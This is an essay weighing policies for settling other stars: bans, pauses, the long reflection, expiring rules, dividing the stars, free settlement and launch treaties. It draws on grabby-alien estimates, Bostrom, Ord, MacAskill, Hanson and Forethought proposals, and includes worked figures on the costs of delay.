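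| Length of pause | Lost if a neighbour would arrive in 400 million years | Lost if it would arrive in 4 billion years | Lost with no neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.0007% | 0.00007% | 0.00002% |
| 1 million years | 0.7% | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| 10 million years | 7% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 100 million years | 58% | 7% | 2% |

The figures in the two middle columns are probably too high, because the other neighbours would be further away than the nearest. But the nearest could be unusually close. In the faster of Hanson and colleagues' two tabulated scenarios, 1 per cent of civilisations meet a neighbour within 6 million years. Such a neighbour would reach Earth in about 12 million years if humanity did not expand. Kipping's equations also give a low chance of early arrival, about one in 5,000 that a wave reaches a given untouched galaxy in the next million years if half the universe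 is already full.

So aliens are a poor reason to hurry. An authority could spend 100,000 years working out how to govern settlements and lose less than a tenth of a per cent of humanity's region, even in the pessimistic column. After ten million years, the loss would be worth worrying about. If a ban lasted until aliens arrived, humanity would lose the whole region, perhaps including Earth.

### Meeting the neighbours with one star

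Hanson and colleagues leave open whether grabby civilisations would fight when they met or keep a peaceful border. A civilisation that had never left home would have to hope for peace. By their lowest estimate, a grabby civilisation would control 100,000 galaxies averaging about 100 million stars each, or ten trillion stars in total. Stone's guess most favourable to defenders is that an attacker needs 20 times the defender's resources, and a grabby civilisation would far exceed that ratio against a civilisation with a single star.

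But safety might not require an equal share of the universe. If Wiblin is right that whoever settles a galaxy first can probably keep it, humanity would mainly need to occupy the Milky Way before anyone else arrived. Fast probes could cross the galaxy in about 100,000 years, so an authority might forbid departures, watch the sky, and lift the ban when astronomers saw a neighbour coming. If the neighbour had started 450 million light-years away, about the closest typical spacing in the grabby model, and expanded at 0.99c, its light would arrive about 4.5 million years before its ships. At 0.999c, the warning would still be 450,000 years. Humanity would lose nearly all the galaxies beyond its own neighbourhood but could keep the Milky Way.

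The plan fails if neighbouring civilisations are hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) challenges the assumption that an expanding civilisation must be conspicuous. Hanson and colleagues also consider regions whose appearance changes only subtly, in which case we can't infer how fast they expand from the empty sky. They suggest that astronomers look for long circular arcs at the edges of such regions. The plan also needs a government that can enforce a ban for millions of years and then reverse it promptly, and doing both may be harder than doing either alone.

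### A border nobody on Earth chose

A world government would not count as a singleton if alien civilisations were within reach, so any singleton from Earth might be temporary. If Hanson and colleagues are right, its territory would also include at most 30 million of the 20 billion reachable galaxies before it met another civilisation's.

Other expanding civilisations would bring back the race for unclaimed galaxies and the pressure to drop any policy that slowed expansion. Both would ease once the civilisations had filled the space between them, provided their defences were strong enough to hold the borders.

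Neighbours would also use the galaxies that humanity leaves unsettled, which would otherwise stay empty. This makes the loss from staying at home smaller if the neighbours live well and larger if they fill their space with suffering.

Control at home would not protect us from galaxy-scale hazards that start elsewhere. Hanson and colleagues note that a grabby civilisation might trigger vacuum decay soon after it appears. Their model would treat this as expansion at exactly light speed, so we would get no warning. But such a bubble is probably a long way off. Kipping's waves could also be bubbles, and if they had filled half the universe, humanity would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of escaping them for the next billion years. If vacuum decay is possible and a galaxy of uncontrolled settlements would start it within a million years, control would still extend civilisation's expected life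 by a factor of a thousand or more. But it would no longer offer permanent safety, which weakens the case for control for someone who mainly cares about the very distant future.

A bubble that started in a human settlement would also destroy neighbouring civilisations. Anyone who cares about them has a reason for control that does not depend on humanity's own survival.

### Norms from outside

Other civilisations might have views about how newcomers should behave. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean the entity or group whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligent machines, gods, or people running a simulation that we live in. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite and so contain infinitely many civilisations. The host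 may have norms, much as countries have the Geneva Conventions.

He gives both selfish and moral reasons to respect them. The selfish reason is that the host might treat us according to how we act, or how it predicts we would act. To make the moral case, he compares us to someone sharing a sleeping compartment on a train with passengers who all want the window open. Even a passenger strong enough to keep it shut may have reason to give way.

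Bostrom's argument is about building superintelligent AI, but it bears on departures from Earth in two opposite ways. If one lawless settlement could give all of humanity a bad name, an authority that checked what left Earth would be useful. Yet he also thinks the host would probably dislike delays that raise the chance that we never build superintelligence. He is particularly wary of institutions that could monitor and police AI worldwide, because they may have incentives to perpetuate and expand their own role. An authority over departures would have the same incentive to turn a pause into a ban.

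A singleton also couldn't simply decide what share of space is fair. Bostrom lists several ways of weighing claims, including one vote per civilisation and one vote per joule of energy, and says we shouldn't insist on the one we like best. Compromise may be fairly easy for us, since he thinks most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred.

All this is speculative. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a LessWrong post, objects that the idea relies on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AI systems and aliens would want and whether they would come to think alike. Most of Bostrom's possible hosts are also beyond the reach of any probe from Earth, so any influence they have on us depends on predictions rather than contact. An authority could not base detailed rules for settlers on norms that nobody has seen. The safest guess is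 that those norms include a rule against endangering everyone else, which Forethought's guards would enforce anyway.

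## Should expansion be banned, licensed, shared out or left free?

Governments could ban the settlement of other stars, delay it, license it, divide the stars among people in advance, or leave people free to settle them. Aliens give little reason to hurry, so the choice depends mostly on how much each policy would improve safety and how it would affect the people living under it.

### A permanent ban

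Almost nobody recommends staying in the solar system forever. Even Stone, who worries more than most about galaxy-scale hazards, calls it "not a serious option" in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, because it gives up nearly everything space has to offer.

Hanson expects a ban all the same. In an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, he notes that humans have enforced shared rules in ever larger groups for at least a million years, and that people tend to give a failing policy, such as the war on drugs, more money instead of dropping it. He thinks a strong world government is likely within a few centuries. It would manage economic competition, overpopulation and changes in people's values at a time when artificial life was greatly speeding up natural selection. A distant settlement could ignore the government's rules, grow without limit and outcompete industries at home. Independent settlements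 would also lower the status of the government's leaders. The government would therefore be tempted to forbid settlements too far away to control.

This prediction could hold even if vacuum decay were impossible and every settlement were peaceful, because a government might still want the ban to control wages or birth rates.

Hanson describes the would-be settlers as rebels trying to get past a blockade, though he never quite says that the ban would be wrong. He also expects officials to play down the evidence for grabby civilisations, because a ban would leave humanity weak if it ever met one.

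The best case for a permanent ban comes from people who care more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, argues that the choice between ensuring there is a future and preventing suffering in it depends on whether the future is likely to be good on balance. That depends partly on the ratio of happiness to suffering and on how much weight each deserves. People who expect a bad balance lose nothing by leaving the stars empty. For everyone else, a permanent ban would give up almost everything, since it would leave us with one of the 2 × 10²¹ stars that *If stars were given out today* estimates humanity could affect.

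### What a delay costs

A pause looks like a large loss if you count the lives that settlers could have led in the meantime. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes our own, assuming it contains 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every century of delay would lose 10²³ lives, or more than ten trillion a second. If settlers used the stars to power computers that ran human minds, the loss would be about 10³⁸ lives a century. Bostrom also mentions an estimate by Ćirković of 10⁴⁶, which assumes that settlers could use all the wasted energy.

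Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because a delay loses only the years it lasts, while a disaster loses everything. Suppose that the stars stay useful for T years and that humanity has a probability p of ever settling them. If a pause of d years raises that probability by Δ, it is worthwhile when

d < T × Δ/(p + Δ).

If T is a billion years, raising the probability from 99 to 100 per cent justifies a pause of 10 million years, roughly Bostrom's figure for one percentage point. A thousand-year pause is justified if it raises the probability by about one in a million. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, also argues against haste, because galaxies drift out of reach slowly.

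The calculation changes for people who value the future less the further away it is. Bostrom says his conclusion still holds with some discounting, but at 1 per cent a year, a one-percentage-point gain in safety would justify a pause of only one year. Somebody who applied that rate would see little value in settling the stars anyway, because a benefit a thousand years away would count for about a twenty-thousandth as much as the same benefit today.

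The answer also changes for people who think that failing to create a happy person harms nobody. On this view, extinction is bad mainly because it would shorten the lives of people who already exist, by about 40 years each in Bostrom's estimate. But if there is even a 1 per cent chance that some of them will live long enough to benefit from space colonization, they might gain so much that speed matters too. Someone with this view must weigh the risk that people will die of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. Existing people most urgently need medicine that stops ageing, though, and a government could forbid departures without slowing that research, since people who expected to live for thousands of years could wait to leave.

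Gottlieb finds a milder version of this view more plausible, in which creating a happy person has some value but less than helping an existing one. He puts the expected number of future people at 10¹⁵ or more, so even if each adds only a little value, the total is enormous, and safety again matters far more than speed.

A more serious problem is that humanity might go extinct during the wait. The table shows the chance that humanity survives a pause if the risk of extinction at home stays constant.

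| Risk per century | Pause of 1,000 years | Pause of 10,000 years | Pause of 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | practically none |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

A 10,000-year pause in expansion does very little harm if the risk of extinction on Earth is one in a million per century, but a great deal if it is one in a hundred. A few settlements inside the solar system, which Earth could still govern, would reduce the risk from asteroids and plagues, but would protect much less against a hostile AI that could follow people there.

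### The long reflection

The best-known proposal for a pause deals with this problem by making humanity safe first. Ord wants people to reduce the risk of extinction and keep it low, then take their time deciding what they want before doing anything irreversible. He calls this second stage the long reflection. In interviews quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years, or perhaps a million, debating what is valuable. He pointed out that Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, so we are probably making comparable mistakes, which settlers could carry to billions of stars. AI systems could supply arguments, but people would do the judging. If people still disagreed at the end, they could devote different parts of the universe to different values.

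Stone wants a narrower pause, a ban on interstellar travel until people understand galaxy-scale hazards and know how to govern a galaxy. Neither pause has a clear end, because nobody can be sure they have found every hazard, and philosophers have disagreed about what is valuable for well over two thousand years.

Hanson thinks a pause like Ord's might never end. He argues in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* that within a few decades, ordinary choices add up to changes that nobody could reverse at a reasonable cost. Stopping all such changes for centuries would require a far stronger and more intrusive government than preventing nuclear war would. People who grew up in a static world would come to see it as normal, even ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. He quotes Felix Stocker, who asks why anyone capable of 10,000 years of collective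 philosophy would ever want to stop. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress could damage the reasoning that the pause is supposed to improve.

A reply, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, attributes the dispute to a difference in values, because Hanson has no strong wish for the distant future to be good by present standards. That may explain why the goal doesn't appeal to him, but it doesn't answer his argument that the pause could become permanent.

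Hanson's objection is much stronger against freezing every irreversible change than against delaying interstellar departures. During such a delay, people could go on inventing things, founding new religions and redesigning their cities. He also allows that people might slow change in a few limited areas for limited times. But a group that could veto the end of the pause would still be a problem.

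### Rules with an expiry date

One solution is a rule that lapses unless people renew it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes this for all major new laws and institutions, and thinks it would be especially useful where nobody yet knows the right answer, as with the use of space resources. Thomas Jefferson suggested that every law should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Members started negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and these came into force four years later.

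A rule that can lapse probably will eventually. If governments had to renew a pause every 20 years and did so 99 per cent of the time, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 10,000. Expiry dates therefore suit a pause of a century or two much better than a long reflection. A pause of that length might be enough for Stone, who cites a median Metaculus forecast of 2248 for the first interstellar mission. Lasting until then would take about eleven renewals, and the chance that all of them succeeded would be about 90 per cent.

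MacAskill also suggests "if… then" agreements, which governments could sign now but would take effect only after some trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Negotiators would have to define that trigger carefully, because Brookings' figure for the space economy in 2025 is already about 0.5 per cent of world output, and much of it comes from services such as satellite navigation that have nothing to do with settlement.

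He also suggests adding a clause to any new space law that would make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, or allow it only for verified scientific purposes. He expects little resistance, since the people who negotiate such laws think rapid expansion is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years. The exception for science would have to exclude self-replicating probes, which could found settlements as well as explore.

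All these rules could eventually lead to a licence. Forethought's plan for guards on probes is the most demanding version. It might also involve a pause until technology had nearly reached its limits, because designers would then know better which dangers to guard against.

### Dividing the stars in advance

If everyone owned a share of the stars before the first ship left, there would be less reason to race. In a 2018 interview, MacAskill suggested dividing the universe into ten billion parts, one for each person, and letting people trade. He guessed that each person might get a thousand galaxies, but by Ord's count of the reachable galaxies, each would get about two.

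How the stars are divided matters a great deal. If today's population shared the Milky Way equally, each person would get about 12 stars. If the stars were divided in proportion to present wealth, each would cost about 4,500 dollars, according to *If stars were given out today*. Elon Musk, with 432 billion dollars at the end of 2024, would get around 100 million stars, and someone with 4,000 dollars in savings would get none.

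The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends how governments should handle advanced AI, ends with some people buying up others' galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that wealth from before advanced AI would become a permanent property right, leaving a permanent underclass, though one that is rich by today's standards. The objection is serious because inheritance taxes, revolutions and new industries can sometimes correct an unfair division on Earth, but none of them could reach the owner of a distant galaxy.

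Equal shares have a different weakness, because owners acting separately may neglect projects they all value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Suppose a thousand people own one star each, and each values a star spent on their own pleasures at 1 and a star spent by anyone on a shared moral project at 0.01. Acting alone, each does better by keeping their star, but if all of them gave their stars to the project, each would value the result at 10. Private ownership by itself will not produce that result, so they need a way to commit together. *Splitting the Sun equally* proposes a simpler arrangement for the solar system, in which people assign their shares of the Sun's output directly to large projects such as making planets habitable.

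Any early division of space would also rest on ignorance. *Carving up the future* notes that Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493, when the Americas were unmapped and Columbus still insisted he had reached Asia. The division is why Brazilians speak Portuguese. But it bound only the two signatories, and England sent John Cabot across the Atlantic in 1497. The essay recommends first agreeing to rule out a short list of outcomes that nearly everyone rejects, such as immortal sadistic dictators or minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering.

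Someone would have to enforce titles to distant stars. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that powerful AI systems are unlikely to respect human contracts any more than people respect the boundaries that dogs mark on trees. In the AI 2040 scenario, a superintelligent guard on each probe would stop settlers from sending out probes to seize other people's stars, and Forethought built its own proposal on this idea. Trade would also be hard to enforce. If someone on Earth spent resources on behalf of a partner in the Andromeda galaxy who had promised to do the same, the partner could cheat for two million years before anyone on Earth heard about it. Dividing the stars would probably need the same guards as licensing, so it is not really an alternative.

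### Free settlement and the chance to escape

Supporters of free settlement think delay and control are the greater dangers. Ćirković, who doubts that distant settlements would fight, argues that colonising space is humanity's only long-term option. Rendall suspects that existential risks are multiplying so fast that we will not survive in the long run unless something changes the situation completely, and thinks settlement could do so. Their case is strongest if life at home remains dangerous (see the first row of the table) and weakest if one settlement could destroy all the others.

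Freedom to leave might also protect people from a bad world government. Settlements beyond its control could provide the outside checks that Bostrom says a bad singleton lacks, such as rival states and places to emigrate to.

Only some of these checks would work between stars. Inventions and news of a better society could reach Earth by radio unless the regime blocked them. An army would struggle to reach Earth, and to win there if defence is strong. A settlement that became richer than Earth would put little pressure on a regime that didn't trade with it, and emigrants would need the regime's permission or a way to leave secretly. So settlements would help the people already living in them more than the regime's victims on Earth.

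They would also have to exist before the government turned bad, because the regime people most needed to flee would also be the one best able to stop ships. This is an argument against even a temporary pause under a single authority. Suppose there were a 10 per cent chance that the authority became a permanent tyranny during a thousand-year pause. Under Bostrom's formula, the pause would then be a mistake unless it reduced other dangers by at least as much, no matter how few galaxies were lost.

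A refuge also creates risks. If the home civilization can stop the refuge from expanding, it can probably interfere in other ways, so the refuge isn't safe from it. If it can't, one refuge could become a million settlements, each able to cause a disaster. People who want to torture others could also leave and settle elsewhere. A good singleton might try to avoid the need for a refuge by keeping a variety of societies under its rule, as Bostrom suggests, but they would survive only as long as the singleton wanted them to.

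### A treaty among the launchers

Ord does not think existential security requires a single point of control. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, Ord guesses that it would be better to have the "bare minimum" of binding international rules needed to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone. A treaty could include everyone who matters as long as only a few governments can launch an interstellar probe.

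MacAskill thinks the United States and China could keep such agreements because they would be playing the same game repeatedly. Suppose each gains 3 a year when both hold back and 1 when both race, and a government that cheats alone gains 5 for a year before the other notices and starts racing too. Cheating gains an extra 2 once and then loses 2 every year, so it is worthwhile only for a government that expects the game to end almost immediately. MacAskill applies this reasoning to limits on new power stations, which each side can count every year.

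Interstellar departures fit the model less well, since punishing the launch wouldn't bring a probe back. But the government that launched it would still be in the solar system, where others could cut off its trade or attack its industry. A treaty can therefore deter governments better than groups that plan to leave on their ship. It would also work better if it limited the giant lasers and self-copying machines that a launch requires, because building those takes time, which gives the other parties a chance to respond.

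Rivals must also prefer a certain share to a gamble on getting everything. Writing about power after superintelligence, MacAskill argues that a certain 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it. This is true for people who would be nearly as happy with fewer stars. A government that valued every extra star equally would value the two options equally and need some other reason to sign a sharing agreement.

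Intelsat is an encouraging precedent for governments sharing something valuable. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, its members voted in proportion to how much they used the system, and a private American company managed it for the first 15 years. Members joined because they wanted satellite communications. An organisation that only refused launch permits would have no comparable benefit to offer, but it might if it also shared out energy from a Dyson swarm.

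A treaty becomes less adequate as more groups learn to build probes, because each new group has to join it or submit to a government that has joined. It could also fail much sooner. MacAskill warns that whoever controls superintelligence might gradually become something like a world government, and other governments would then have little power to enforce the treaty.

### Would control stay limited to launches?

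An authority set up to stop launches would have good reasons to do more. Forethought's guards would also watch for new superintelligent machines that might overpower them, check how settlers used their computers, and perhaps collect taxes for projects that benefit everyone. Voters could add new prohibitions, which every guard would then enforce. The *AI 2040* plan also has rules against torture and slavery. A commenter welcomes the plan's admission that both are hard to define and that defining them might require an advanced AI to work out what counts as a bad experience. A body that enforced those rules would have to judge what was happening inside people's homes and computers.

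Each of these additions is defensible, since a settlement that tortures its inhabitants is much worse than one that left without a permit. The people in charge might also want more power for its own sake. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would expand its own powers like a human bureaucracy. That is fair for a well-designed machine, but officials would probably run the system before one existed, and Hanson's remark about status applies to them. If workshops could build probes, officials would also have a reason to search them.

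A treaty would make it harder for the authority to take on new powers, because each government could refuse to grant them or could let the agreement expire. That protection would end once any settlement had a guard that could defeat everyone around it, since no government could then remove the guard. The parties would have to agree on the limits of the guard's power before they licensed the first probe.
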